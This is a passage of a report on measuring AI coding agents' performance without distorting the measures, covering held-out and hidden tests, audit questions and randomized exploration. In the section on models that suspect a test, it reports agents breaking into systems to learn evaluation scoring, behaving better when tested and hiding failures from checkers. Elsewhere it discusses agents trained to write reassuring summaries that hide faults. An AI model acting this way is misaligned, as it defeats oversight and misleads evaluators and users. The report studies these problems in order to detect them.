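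With its final instructions, the trained agent made an average profit of $2,419 per quarter on business 5 but lost $4,495 on business 6. Some of the difference may come from having tuned the instructions on business 5. Business 6 was probably also harder, because its only reliable backup suppliers took two days to deliver. GPT-6 Astra, which the researchers had not trained, earned $1,969 on business 6, compared with its average of $7,749 across all tasks.

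To measure the effect of training, the researchers also ran the untrained model on business 6 with the same instructions. It lost $5,984, which was $1,489 more than the trained agent lost, with a standard error of $1,133 on the difference. The test covered only 12 quarters for each version, so it could not show clearly whether training had raised profit. As with NAEP, keeping a measure out of training protects it from distortion but does not reduce noise.

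The sealed business, business 6, uses the same profit formula as the first four businesses. Testing the agent there could reveal that it had learned tricks specific to those four. But if the formula had a loophole, the agent could exploit it in business 6 too. The designers tried to block such loopholes by deducting the value of lost customers and of stock that would spoil before anyone bought it.

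Held-out data can mislead even when it is kept properly separate from training. In another experiment, Bansal and colleagues trained a model to imitate 65,235 actions from the most profitable runs. Its prediction error on held-out actions fell from 0.499 to 0.273. When they let it run the business from day 60, errors ended 17 of 24 attempts early, and none of the 24 beat the profit of the original run. The held-out score measured how well the model could predict another agent's next action, and it was a poor guide to whether the model could run the business itself.

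### Tracking a withheld reference during optimization

In *OPERA*, Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had language models run simulated optical experiments, such as shaping a beam of light or reconstructing a surface in three dimensions. After each step, the model saw a performance score. The researchers separately compared the result with the true answer, which the model never saw, and counted the steps on which the score rose but the result did not improve.

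When the models saw only the score, the mismatch occurred in 23.6% to 39.0% of decisions across three kinds of experiment. When they also saw diagnostic measurements, such as the light falling outside the intended area, it occurred in 0.9% to 1.9%. The models' weights didn't change during the experiment, so the mismatch came from choosing actions by the score, not from training on it.

The result suggests that richer feedback can prevent much of the damage. For example, a coding agent's reward might include the server's error logs as well as the user's reaction. But Xu and colleagues could show that the diagnostics helped only because they had kept the true answer out of the models' decisions. A simulation provides the exact true answer, whereas a software company would have to pay somebody to find it.

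### Spillover

A measure that the company never acts on can still lose diagnostic value if it shares a weakness with the target signal, an effect called spillover. Suppose that training on acceptance teaches the agent to write more reassuring summaries, and that expert reviewers read the summary before they look at the code. Before training, 150 of 1,000 sessions fail and reviewers catch 80% of the failures, or 120. After training, 160 of 1,000 sessions fail but reviewers catch only 60% of the failures, or 96. The number of failures that reviewers catch has fallen by 20%, while the actual number of failures has risen by 7%.

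If there are no false alarms, the measured failure rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of failures that reviewers catch. The measured rate falls whenever that share shrinks by a larger factor than the true rate grows.

Spillover may also have affected NAEP. Klein and colleagues cite evidence that Texas excluded more pupils with disabilities over time, while the country overall excluded fewer, and that more Texan pupils dropped out or repeated a year. Leaving out weaker pupils raises the average on any test, as does teaching general test-taking skills. The gap between the state test and NAEP can therefore understate how much of the state's gain was inflation.

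Critics raised the same concern about Kentucky's reading gains on the 1998 NAEP. The state's own test helped resolve it because, as Wise explains, that test included pupils with disabilities. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that a researcher used the state test's data to compare the pupils NAEP had left out with similar pupils who had taken the state test, and concluded that the gains were as large as first reported. A target signal can therefore help check a held-out measure if it covers cases that the held-out measure misses.

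Automatic judges are especially likely to share weaknesses. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, points out that reward models and the metrics used to evaluate language models do much the same job and have many of the same faults. Such judges may, for example, prefer confident-sounding answers or give more weight to style than to content. In one of Gehrmann's tests, two language models judging whether the source article supported a summary agreed 89% of the time, while human raters agreed 73% of the time. Gehrmann takes this as a sign that the models rely on similar features of the text. A company that trains with one model as the judge and audits with another may therefore get much less independent evidence than it expects.

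A measure can miss a failure because it never covered it, which is different from spillover. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, public sycophancy tests missed the chatbot's harmful advice to a few users, but training hadn't made the tests any worse at detecting what they did cover.

A company can test for spillover directly by giving reviewers the same work to check and including the agent's summary for only some of them, chosen at random. If reviewers find more faults without the summary, the summary is making faults harder for them to notice, and probably for users too. Repeating the comparison after each round of training would show whether the effect is growing.

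## Hidden and rotating measures

A company can try to protect a held-out measure by keeping it secret, or by replacing it before anyone has learned to satisfy it. How well secrecy works depends on who knows about the measure. Suppose a hidden test catches the double discount by reloading the online shop's checkout page. Even if the test stays out of the training data and the reward, an engineer who knows that the hidden tests reload pages will probably add page reloads to the training tasks. The agent then gets better at reloads, and the test becomes a weaker measure of how it handles faults it wasn't trained to handle.

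A customer can also hide tests from the agent's supplier. The shop's owner could check finished work privately, but asking the agent to fix what failed puts the test in the supplier's logs, and perhaps in its next round of training.

Even a test that nobody reads gives something away each time the company uses it to decide on a release.

### How release decisions use up a hidden test

If ten versions of an agent would each pass 80% of similar tasks in the long run, each version's score on a hidden test of 1,000 tasks has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. The highest of the ten scores will on average be 1.54 standard errors too high, at about 82%. With 100 such versions, the highest score will on average be 2.51 standard errors too high, at about 83%.

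These figures follow from the normal distribution. If Φ(x) is the chance that one version scores less than x standard errors above its true level, the chance that all n do is Φ(x)ⁿ. This equals one half when x is 1.50 for ten versions and 2.46 for 100. The calculation assumes independent errors, but versions of one agent often fail the same tasks, so the real inflation is usually smaller.

A five-hour cycle like Cursor's would allow about 1,750 release decisions a year. If a new version replaces the old one only when it scores higher on the same hidden tasks, the version in use at the end of the year is the top scorer of all 1,750. Without any real improvement, its score would be about 3.4 standard errors too high, at 84% instead of 80%. The team would see what looked like slow progress over the year, but the agent would still score about 80% on 1,000 fresh tasks.

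Much more information about a hidden measure leaks when people use each result to decide what to try next than when they only choose among finished versions. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, cite Kaggle competitions, where contestants submit models repeatedly and see each one's score on a fixed secret test set. Kaggle bases the final ranking on a second, unused set, and comparing scores on the two sets often reveals significant overfitting to the first. The standard remedy is to use fresh data for every new analysis, but dividing a fixed supply among m analyses leaves each with only 1/m of it.

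The same researchers simulated the problem in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015). An analyst gets 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples. Each example has 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip, so no rule can predict the labels of new examples more than 50% of the time. The analyst keeps the attributes whose correlation with the label has the same sign in both sets and is at least one standard deviation from zero in both. The classifier then predicts each label by a vote of the 500 kept attributes most strongly correlated with the label in the training set. It appears to be right over 63% of the time on both sets.

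A rough calculation explains the 63%. About 500 of the 10,000 attributes pass both checks by luck, and their correlation with the holdout labels averages about 0.015. Over 500 votes, this gives an expected sum of 7.6, with a standard deviation of √500, or 22.4. The expected sum is therefore 0.34 standard deviations above zero, and a normal variable with that mean is positive 63% of the time.

The inflation is 13 percentage points, or more than 25 standard errors. Picking the best of 10,000 finished classifiers would have inflated the score by only about 3.9 standard errors. So a team that merges hundreds of small changes, each because it raised the hidden score, risks far more inflation than a team that tests hundreds of finished versions and ships the best.

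### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm, Thresholdout, that controls an analyst's access to hidden data. It takes an open set that the analyst can study freely, a hidden set, a threshold T, a noise level σ and a budget B. A query is any rule that gives each example a score from 0 to 1, such as whether a new version passes a task, and the analyst wants to know the average score.

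1. At the start, Thresholdout adds random noise to T, so that nobody knows the exact threshold.
2. When a query arrives, it refuses to answer if the budget has run out. Otherwise, it computes the average on both sets and draws some more noise.
3. If the gap between the two averages doesn't exceed the noisy threshold plus the new noise, it returns the average on the open set, which the analyst could have worked out alone.
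4. If the gap is larger, it returns the hidden average plus noise, takes one off the budget and draws a new noisy threshold.

The noise comes from Laplace distributions, which are symmetric and peak at zero, with scales of 2σ for the threshold, 4σ for the comparison and σ for the answer.

Suppose T is 4 percentage points. If a version passes 85% of the open tasks and 83% of the hidden ones, the answer will usually be 85%, and the team learns only that the gap is small. If another version passes 92% of the open tasks and 81% of the hidden ones, the answer will be close to 81%, and the budget shrinks by one.

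The noise makes the procedure differentially private, which means that changing any single hidden example barely alters the probability of any answer. The team can still learn how well the agent does on tasks of this kind, but it learns very little about the quirks of these particular tasks, which it would need to overfit.

The number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as the budget grows more slowly than the square of that size. A query uses up budget only when the open set was misleading for it. The budget suits a careful analyst, but an agent trained hard on the open tasks could exhaust it within weeks.

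The formal guarantee also requires a very large hidden set. For 1,750 queries, a budget of 20, answers within five percentage points and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 146 million examples. Dwork and colleagues write that they don't intend the values in the proof for direct application. In their simulation, they used less noise and only 10,000 hidden examples. Thresholdout's reported accuracy was then off by up to four points, instead of 13. When they made 20 of the attributes slightly predictive, the analyst still found a good classifier. The evidence for using Thresholdout at a realistic size therefore comes more from simulations like this one than from the proof.

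The method in *The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) goes further and reveals only whether a hypothesis passed. It suits a scientist who tries many wrong hypotheses and stops after finding a few right ones. A release gate is closer to the opposite case, because most versions should pass and the failures carry most of the information. For this case, Dwork and colleagues offer a second algorithm, SparseValidate, which limits how many failures it reports. A year of 1,750 verdicts could carry up to 1,750 bits. If at most 20 are failures, there are no more than 1,750²⁰ possible sequences, so the verdicts carry at most about 215 bits.

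Engineers whose release has failed need to know why. A company can let them read the failed tasks if it then moves those tasks to the open set and writes new hidden ones, because it would be unwise to keep testing releases on tasks the engineers have already seen.

### Hiding a poor measure doesn't improve it

Thresholdout protects only against mistaking luck on a sample for a high average in the population. It doesn't improve the measure itself. If the hidden data were users' reactions and the query were the acceptance rate, Thresholdout could report that rate accurately while the double discount still counted as a success.

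Fresh traffic has the same limit. In the earlier invented comparison, version B had more failures but drew fewer complaints over 10,000 sessions. Ten million new sessions would only have made the company more confident in the wrong choice. But fresh traffic reflects changes in what users ask for better than a fixed hidden set does.

Hidden measures are also subject to Goodhart's law. *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 16* (2026) endorses Koretz and Hamilton's earlier argument that evidence of a test's validity from low-stakes conditions is not enough to support using the test for accountability. A company that validated a hidden measure before training should therefore validate it again once releases depend on it.

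### Audit questions inside the real test

*Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) proposes putting some unfamiliar questions into the high-stakes test itself to detect coaching on the test's usual style of question. Pupils would then answer both kinds on the same day and with the same motivation, which is hard to arrange with a separate audit test such as NAEP.

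Some audit questions cover content that the test normally leaves out, and others cover the usual content in an unusual form. One guide to the Massachusetts state test advised pupils to use the "popular Pythagorean ratios" 3:4:5 and 5:12:13, because questions on Pythagoras' theorem generally needed whole-number answers. An audit question could have an answer that isn't a whole number and allow calculators. This would distinguish pupils who understand the theorem from those who can answer the usual questions only because they memorized the ratios.

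A company could do something similar with a coding agent by running a few unfamiliar checks alongside the routine ones and leaving the unfamiliar ones out of the reward. If training raises the pass rate much more on the routine checks than on the unfamiliar ones, the agent has probably learned more about passing the routine checks than about doing the work.

Koretz and Béguin describe five designs, which differ mostly in when the audit questions enter the test. If the questions are included from the first year, researchers can measure how hard they are before any coaching. But at that point nobody knows which patterns teachers will exploit, and the questions may become familiar. One design reduces that risk by calibrating several sets of questions at the start and alternating them.

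In another design, test developers add the audit questions after a few years to target known coaching tricks, so they have no baseline. If teachers have coached pupils on the questions that developers repeat to compare years, the developers mistake the resulting gains for real learning. The whole scale then drifts upwards, which makes new audit questions look harder than they are. A fourth design combines early and late audit questions. The fifth also gives both kinds to pupils in another school system who never had the coaching, but those pupils may not try very hard, and their schools gain little from taking part.

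An AI company can avoid much of this trouble by saving old versions of its agent. Engineers can then run newly written checks on the agent from before training, whereas a school can't give a new test to its pupils of three years ago. Suppose the old version passes 70% of the routine checks and 60% of the new ones, and the current version passes 90% and 65%. The gain is 20 points on the routine checks and 5 on the new ones.

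### Three trials in New York

Koretz, Jennings and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments*, tested whether audit questions could detect score inflation on New York State's mathematics tests in grades 4, 7 and 8. They already knew that the scores were inflated. Over the programme's first three years, average eighth-grade scores had risen nearly seven times as much as the state's NAEP scores did over the four years spanning that period.

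In the first trial, researchers put six audit questions into each form of a field test, which tried out new questions on small samples of pupils. In the second, the state allowed up to four audit questions in each form of the real test. The third used questions on previously untested parts of the curriculum, which the state itself had added to make the test less predictable.

Without a baseline from before the coaching, a low score on the audit questions could just mean that they were harder, so the researchers compared groups of pupils. Schools had most to gain from coaching "bubble students", who had scored just below the pass mark for proficiency the year before. If the audit worked, these pupils should do particularly badly on the audit questions relative to the routine ones.

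In grade 4, this happened in all seven trial samples that the researchers kept. They dropped one other sample because its data were too noisy. All seven results were statistically significant, six of them at p < 0.001. Low-income pupils showed a similar but weaker pattern. In the third trial, the effect of poverty was about a third as large as the effect of being a bubble student. Comparisons between schools were less consistent. Schools with more bubble students had significantly larger gaps in three of the four grade 4 samples from the second and third trials, but not in the first trial.

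The higher grades gave weaker results. Most of the seventh-grade audit questions were barely harder than the routine ones, which suggests they were too familiar to work as an audit. The researchers had deliberately kept many of the changes small so that only unfamiliarity would affect the difficulty. In one grade of the third trial, the routine test itself may have become so much less predictable that the audit questions no longer stood out.

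Unfamiliar questions can at least sometimes detect inflation that is already known to exist. Treating a small gap as proof of no inflation would be risky, because the audit questions may have failed to detect it. The trials also couldn't measure how large the inflation was. A saved early version of an agent would help measure the size, but it wouldn't make up for having too few questions. Running the same four unfamiliar checks on a million sessions would give precise results for those four checks, but it wouldn't show how the agent does on others.

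### Being vague about the target

An organization can also partly hide a measure by announcing several and not saying which will count. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examines the English health service's targets in the early 2000s, when the government gave hospitals and ambulance services star ratings. Some hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring emergency department waiting times. Some left patients in ambulances outside until they could be sure of treating them within the four-hour target. Bevan and Hood recommended making the assessment less predictable, although this would also make it less transparent.

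Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*, analyse when such vagueness helps the employer. In their model, a worker has two tasks and privately knows which is easier, while the employer needs both done. If the worker doesn't know how the employer will weight the results, putting all their effort into the easier task is risky, so a risk-averse worker will divide it more evenly. But the worker then bears more risk for the same total effort. Vague schemes do best when the employer badly needs both tasks and the worker only slightly prefers one of them.

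This argument doesn't carry over well to training a model, because ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward and has no aversion to risk. Suppose a given amount of training can raise either an agent's score for correct code by one point or its score for reassuring summaries by three, and the company flips a coin in each round to decide which score to reward. Working on correctness then earns 0.5 on average and working on reassurance earns 1.5, the same as if the company had announced an equal weighting, so training will favour reassurance. Rewarding whichever score is lower would do more to keep the two in balance.

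The engineers, by contrast, probably dislike risk because they have careers and deadlines. A team that doesn't know which of six hidden measures will decide the next release has a reason to attend to all six. Hiding which measure counts may therefore be more useful for controlling how people choose versions than for controlling what the model learns.

### What rotation costs

Regularly replacing a measure limits how much anyone can learn about it, but makes scores hard to compare over time. Suppose an agent passes 82% of the hidden tasks in June, and the July version passes 74% of a new set. The agent may have got worse, or the new tasks may be harder. Schools deal with this by repeating some questions from one test to the next, but Neal pointed out that these questions also make the best practice material.

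Saved versions of the agent also help separate changes in the agent from changes in the tasks. Suppose the June agent passed 82% of June's tasks, and the July agent passes 74% of July's. If the June agent passes 71% of July's tasks, the July agent is three points better on them, and the new tasks are 11 points harder for the June agent. This only works if the company has kept the old agent's tools and settings as well as its weights, and the graders haven't become stricter. The method doesn't work for user reactions, because June's users can't react again to July's tasks.

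Rotation also makes each measurement noisier. A company with 12,000 hidden tasks could use them all every month, or use 1,000 new ones each month and then retire them. At a pass rate of 80%, the standard error is about 0.4 percentage points with the full set and 1.3 with a monthly set. A one-point decline would be fairly clear with the full set but easy to miss with a monthly one. Some compromise seems sensible, such as retiring a fraction of the tasks every month and keeping a small reserve for rare checks.

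The harm to outsiders is harder to quantify. A customer or regulator can't judge a test that nobody outside the company has seen, and a company that changes its measures every quarter can drop the ones that make it look bad. It would help to publish each set of measures after retiring it, and to give someone else a sealed copy beforehand so that the company couldn't rewrite it later. Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest that scientific journals could hold researchers' hidden data and answer each proposed hypothesis with a single bit. An outside auditor could do the same for an AI company, which would also keep the test from the company's own engineers.

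### Models that suspect a test

We can no longer safely assume, as this report has so far, that an agent behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a recent model very often considered that it might be in an evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, found in an investigation published in August 2026 that agents had broken into another company's systems, seemingly mainly to learn how their evaluation was scored.

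A hidden test can be misleading even if its contents never leak, because an agent may fail less often when it suspects it is being tested. Suppose an agent fails 2% of tasks when it suspects a test and 10% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 90% of the hidden tasks but in only 5% of ordinary sessions, the hidden test will show a failure rate of 2.8%, while the rate in ordinary sessions will be 9.6%. Rotating the tasks won't help if the new ones look just as artificial as the old ones.

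A company can estimate this effect by mixing hidden tasks copied from real sessions with tasks its staff invented, matching them for difficulty, and comparing the failure rates. It can also keep the scoring program on a computer the agent can't reach, which makes the scoring rule harder to find but doesn't stop the agent from suspecting a test. The more promising approach is to choose which ordinary sessions to check only after the agent has finished them. The agent then can't tell during a session whether it will be checked, although an agent that expects occasional checks may still hide its failures from the checkers.

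## Randomized exploration and logged probabilities

Ordinary sessions look less artificial than hidden tests, but they record reactions only to what the product did. If a coding tool withholds a suggestion, nobody can accept or reject it. A tool trained on past reactions withholds many suggestions, and its logs contain no sign of which ones it was wrong to withhold. The usual remedy is to decide at random in a small share of cases and record the probability of each decision.

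### Suggestions that nobody saw

*When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter for GitHub Copilot built from the logs of 535 programmers at Microsoft. They had seen 168,807 suggestions and accepted about a fifth of them. One model uses only the code and the programmer's recent behaviour, and can rule out a suggestion before Copilot generates it. If its prediction is uncertain, Copilot generates the suggestion and a second model estimates the chance that the programmer will accept it. The filter hides the suggestion if that chance is low.

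At one setting, the filter would have hidden 52.9% of the suggestions in the test data, and programmers had rejected 91.3% of those. Mozannar and colleagues calculate that the acceptance rate would have risen from 22.5% to 45.6%, but they expect this is an overestimate. A direct count also gives a lower rate, 38%. Out of every 1,000 suggestions, programmers accepted 225. The filter would have hidden 529, including 46 accepted ones, which leaves 179 accepted out of 471. This is still a large increase, but the filter would also have hidden one in five of the accepted suggestions.

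The researchers could count those 46 only because Copilot had shown them. Once a filter like this is running, programmers can't react to the suggestions it hides. GitHub has built a minimal version into Copilot, and *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) and *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) describe similar filters, also trained on what developers accepted. If the underlying code model later improves, programmers might welcome many of the suggestions that an old filter still hides. The acceptance rate wouldn't reveal this, because it covers only the suggestions that were shown. The filter could also reinforce its own mistakes. It uses the programmer's last five responses, so someone who has rejected several suggestions in a row may see fewer and have fewer chances to accept one.

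Mozannar and colleagues would let programmers call up a hidden suggestion with a keyboard shortcut. This would produce some reactions, but only from people who wanted help at that moment, and they would probably accept more suggestions than others would.

Estimating the missing reactions from similar suggestions that programmers saw is also risky. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, explain why with a medical example. Open surgery for kidney stones succeeded in 78% of cases and a less invasive procedure in 83%. But surgery did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). The less invasive procedure looked better overall because doctors had mostly used it on small stones, which are easier to treat. Splitting the cases by size corrects the comparison, but this is possible only because somebody recorded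 the size. A company can't be sure that it has recorded everything that affects both what its filter hides and what programmers would accept.

### Releasing a random few

Suppose the filter would hide 10,000 suggestions in a month. The company shows a random 5% of them anyway, and programmers accept 100 of these 500. Each suggestion shown stands for 20 that the filter would hide, so programmers would have accepted about 2,000 of the 10,000. The standard error is 10,000 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 500), or about 180, so the true number is probably between 1,650 and 2,350. If the company had tuned the filter so that programmers would reject 91% of what it hides, it would have expected them to accept only about 900, so the filter appears to be hiding more than twice as many wanted suggestions as intended.

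This calculation treats the 500 reactions as independent. If they came from 100 sessions with five suggestions each, and reactions within a session correlated at 0.3, the standard error would be about 265.

Stripe, which processes online payments, uses the same method to check its fraud model. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk by Manapat published in 2018, describes retraining such a model a year after the original, with the same features and algorithm, and getting much worse results. Manapat attributes the decline to the original model having blocked suspicious payments all year, rather than to fraudsters adapting. Stripe never learns whether a blocked payment was fraudulent, so the new model could learn only from the payments the original had allowed.

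Stripe solved this by letting some of these payments through. In Manapat's illustration, 100,000 out of a million payments score high enough on risk to be blocked. Stripe releases 5,000 of them at random, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent, which suggests that about 80,000 of the 100,000 are. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments had low scores and went through as usual. The model thus catches about 80,000 of 90,000 fraudulent payments, a sensitivity of 89%. Without the random release, Stripe would know about the 10,000 it missed but couldn't estimate how many it caught.

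A uniform 5% release rate is wasteful because the model rates the highest-scoring payments as almost certain fraud, and releasing them mostly just lets fraud through. Stripe releases more of the payments close to the threshold and very few of the riskiest. Each released payment then counts as one divided by its probability of release, so a payment released with probability 0.2 counts as five. Manapat also recommends releasing or blocking whole payment sessions, since a fraudster may try the same card ten times in a row. For the same reason, a company testing a coding agent should usually randomize whole sessions rather than single turns.

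### What to record

The weights are accurate only if the recorded probabilities are. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (2016), which introduces Microsoft's Decision Service, lists incorrect data collection among the common faults of systems that learn from their own decisions. According to *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019), the Decision Service logs each choice as it makes it and attaches the outcome when it arrives.

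For the suggestion filter, a usable record would contain the following:

| What to record | Example | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The situation as the filter saw it | The open file and the last five responses | The file will have changed by the time anyone looks |
| The versions of the model and the filter | Tuesday's second release | Nobody can tell which policy made the choice |
| What the filter would normally have done | Hide | Random releases look like ordinary suggestions |
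| What the product did | Show | Nobody knows whether the user had anything to react to |
| The probability of doing that | 0.05 | Nobody knows how many cases this one stands for |
| A session identifier | 48213 | Nobody can match a later revert to the suggestion |

The company should also log the 9,500 suggestions that stayed hidden, each with its 0.95 probability of being hidden. Reconstructing these probabilities later is difficult, especially for a product like Composer, whose weights can change every five hours.

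The log should record what the user actually saw, which may differ from the plan. In *Banner Ads Considered Harmful*, Gwern describes switching a website's ads on and off in random two-day blocks for most of 2017. A few months in, Google's reports showed some ads appearing on days that were supposed to have none. The code used the date on each visitor's computer, so visitors in other time zones were on a different schedule. Gwern used Google's count of ads displayed to correct the analysis, and estimated that ads would have reduced traffic by 14% if every visitor had seen them.

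### Randomizing a setting

A company can also randomize a setting slightly instead of reversing decisions. Bottou and colleagues did this on Bing, where an advertisement has to reach a minimum score, called a reserve, to appear above the search results. For each page, they multiplied the reserves by a random number that averaged 1 and lay between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95% of cases. They used 22 million result pages, collected over five weeks, to estimate what would have happened with other reserves.

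Bing had actually cut the reserves by about 18% on a separate set of pages over the same weeks, and the results there closely matched the estimates for that change. The randomization slightly increased the number of prominent advertisements but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue. The estimates became much less certain for reserves outside the range the random numbers had covered.

An agent has similar settings, such as how unsure it must be before it asks the user a question. When Composer was asking too many questions, Cursor could have varied that threshold at random to see how users reacted when Composer made an edit instead of asking.

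### What a recovered reaction means

Randomization adds reactions that the logs would otherwise lack, but it doesn't make a reaction a more reliable sign of whether the work was good. If 30 of the 100 accepted suggestions in the example contain faults that the programmers overlooked, the estimate of 2,000 acceptances is still correct, but about 600 of those would be for faulty code.

Rejections are ambiguous too. Mozannar and colleagues point out that a rejected suggestion may still have been useful. In an earlier study, they asked 21 programmers to look back over 1,096 suggestions and label what they had been doing at the time. A model given these labels predicted acceptance correctly 83.6% of the time, compared with 61.9% without them. So a rejection may depend more on whether the programmer was paying attention than on the code.

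Stripe has a much better signal because cardholders see charges on their statements and have a good reason to dispute any they didn't make, though this can take two months. A fraudulent payment that nobody disputes still counts as legitimate, but these are probably rare compared with the faults that developers miss in code.

### Separating changes in users from changes in the product

Randomizing single decisions also misses effects that build up over weeks. Bottou and colleagues randomized each page separately, regardless of who viewed it, so their estimates assume that users don't change in response to the new settings. They recommend testing this assumption with other measures, such as human ratings of ad relevance.

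Google studied such changes in how people respond to advertisements. People who see many poor advertisements learn to ignore them, which Google calls ads blindness, and people who see good ones learn to look at them. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain that running an A/B test for longer doesn't measure this learning well, because showing more advertisements also changes the number of clicks immediately. This direct effect varies with the season and with other updates to the system, and even small variations can hide the slower change in users.

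One solution is to give both groups the same product after the test. Any remaining difference in their behaviour must then come from what they experienced during the test. But this gives no results until the test ends, which can take months.

Google therefore added a group that changes every day. One set of users, identified by browser cookies, gets the new advertisement settings for the whole test. Each day, Google also gives those settings to a new random sample of users who almost always get the old ones. Both groups see the same system that day, so a difference in how often they click reflects what each has learned from past exposure. Across ten changes to the number or ranking of advertisements, users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, along curves with a common learning rate. A typical study lasted about three months.

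The full paper, *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), found that the learning depended on the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked. Google roughly halved the number of ads in its mobile search over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that this benefited both users and the business. Gwern notes that the paper doesn't report how much the cuts affected whether people left or used the search engine less.

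Long experiments can produce very different estimates of an effect than short ones. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Huang, Reiley and Riabov (2024) assigned almost 35 million listeners of the music service Pandora to nine levels of advertising and kept them there for 21 months. Listeners were three times as sensitive to advertising as a one-month experiment would have measured.

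Google's daily comparison would suit an AI agent well. Suppose regular users of a new version accept 89% of its edits, while people who normally use the old version and get the new one for a day accept 84%. Both groups are using the same agent, so the five-point gap comes from what regular users have learned. They may have learned to write better requests or to stop reading the edits. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, but it would show a company that acceptance has risen for reasons other than the agent's work. Switching agents for a day might also unsettle people, so the company should repeat the comparison with other versions.

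Users in the Google study learned from experience because they could tell whether a click had been worthwhile. Users who never discover an agent's hidden faults can't learn this way, so even a 21-month test wouldn't make them more suspicious.

### Keeping some users on an old version

Some companies keep a control group for much longer than a single test. Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that Facebook's testing platform has a holdout group that gets none of the changes under test, so the company can measure the combined long-run effect of many changes. An AI company could keep a random 1% of its users on last January's version of its agent.

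Suppose both groups accepted 82% of edits in January. By December, users of the updated agent accept 89% and users of the frozen agent accept 78%. The frozen agent hasn't changed, so the four-point fall must come from its users, their tasks or the software around it. If the same changes affected both groups equally, a year of updates raised acceptance by 11 points, not the seven the company would have measured without a frozen group.

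That assumption gets weaker with time. Users of the better agent may start giving it harder tasks, which makes the updates look less helpful than they were. The frozen agent also has no training data on programming libraries released since January, so it falls behind even if the updates haven't improved older kinds of work. Dissatisfied users also leave, which raises the average acceptance rate among those who remain. If 600 users accept 85% of edits and 400 accept 65%, the average is 77%, assuming equal use. If 300 of the less satisfied users leave, it rises to 82% without any change in the agent or in anyone's opinion of it. The company should therefore also compare retention among all users originally assigned to each group.

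A frozen group alone can't show whether the 11 points came from better code or more reassuring summaries. A company could find out by checking the true outcomes of a sample of sessions from each group, because the frozen group's sessions used an old version on this December's tasks for comparable users.

### Costs and limits

Some users get worse service so that the company can learn. In the suggestion example, programmers had to dismiss 400 suggestions they didn't want, which is a minor burden. Letting suspicious payments through costs money, and Manapat imagines a risk team budgeting $10,000 a month for it. Keeping people on an old agent for a year is harder to justify, particularly if they pay the same as everyone else. The company would at least have to give them security fixes, so the old version could never stay entirely unchanged.

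Very small probabilities save money but make the estimates unstable. When Stripe first tracked its fraud model's performance over a rolling 90 days, the results moved sharply whenever a payment released with a probability of 1 in 10,000 entered or left the period, because each one counts as 10,000 payments. In the suggestion example, a single acceptance with that weight would raise the estimate from 2,000 to 12,000. A minimum probability of 1% would limit any one case to a weight of 100, but would mean releasing more cases that the model is confident about.

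Some actions shouldn't have even a 1% chance of being chosen. Bottou and colleagues say that some advertising policies aren't worth exploring, for instance because they are known to encourage fraud. A coding agent can reasonably choose at random between two edits that the user can undo, but not between asking permission to delete a customer database and deleting it without asking. The company's logs will then contain no user reactions to the unapproved deletion, and reweighting the logs can't replace them, so the company has to test that behaviour on a copy of the database.

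## Estimating an untried version from old logs

If an agent chose between actions at random and the company logged the probability of each choice, the company can use those sessions to estimate how well a new version would perform before any user tries it. This method is called off-policy evaluation. It lets the company compare many candidate versions using the same log, without exposing users to the bad ones.

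### Weighting the logged sessions

Suppose a coding agent can respond to a request by asking a clarifying question or by editing the code straight away. The old version asks 10% of the time, and the new version would ask 50% but otherwise behave identically. The old version's log therefore contains too few sessions with a question to represent the new version, so the company has to count each of them more heavily, as a pollster does after reaching too few young voters.

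*Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2016) writes x for the situation, a for the action and r for the outcome. The old policy takes action a with probability μ(a | x), and the new one with probability π(a | x). Inverse probability weighting estimates the new policy's average outcome from n logged sessions as

V = (1/n) Σ wᵢrᵢ, where wᵢ = π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / μ(aᵢ | xᵢ)

Suppose users accept the work in 60% of sessions where the agent asked a question and 80% of those where it acted without asking. In this example, auditors also check every session and find the work correct in 90% of the sessions with a question and 70% of those without one.

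| | Asked | Acted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged sessions | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Weight | 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 | 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 | |
| Sessions after weighting | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Accepted, as logged | 60 | 720 | 780 |
| Accepted, after weighting | 300 | 400 | 700 |
| Audited successes, as logged | 90 | 630 | 720 |
| Audited successes, after weighting | 450 | 350 | 800 |

Estimated acceptance falls from 78% to 70%, while estimated success rises from 72% to 80%. A company that scores versions by acceptance would therefore reject the change, and one that scores them by audited outcomes would adopt it. Both estimates are correct and use the same sessions and weights. Weighting corrects for how often the old version took each action, but not for anything that acceptance misses.

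### Self-normalized and doubly robust estimates

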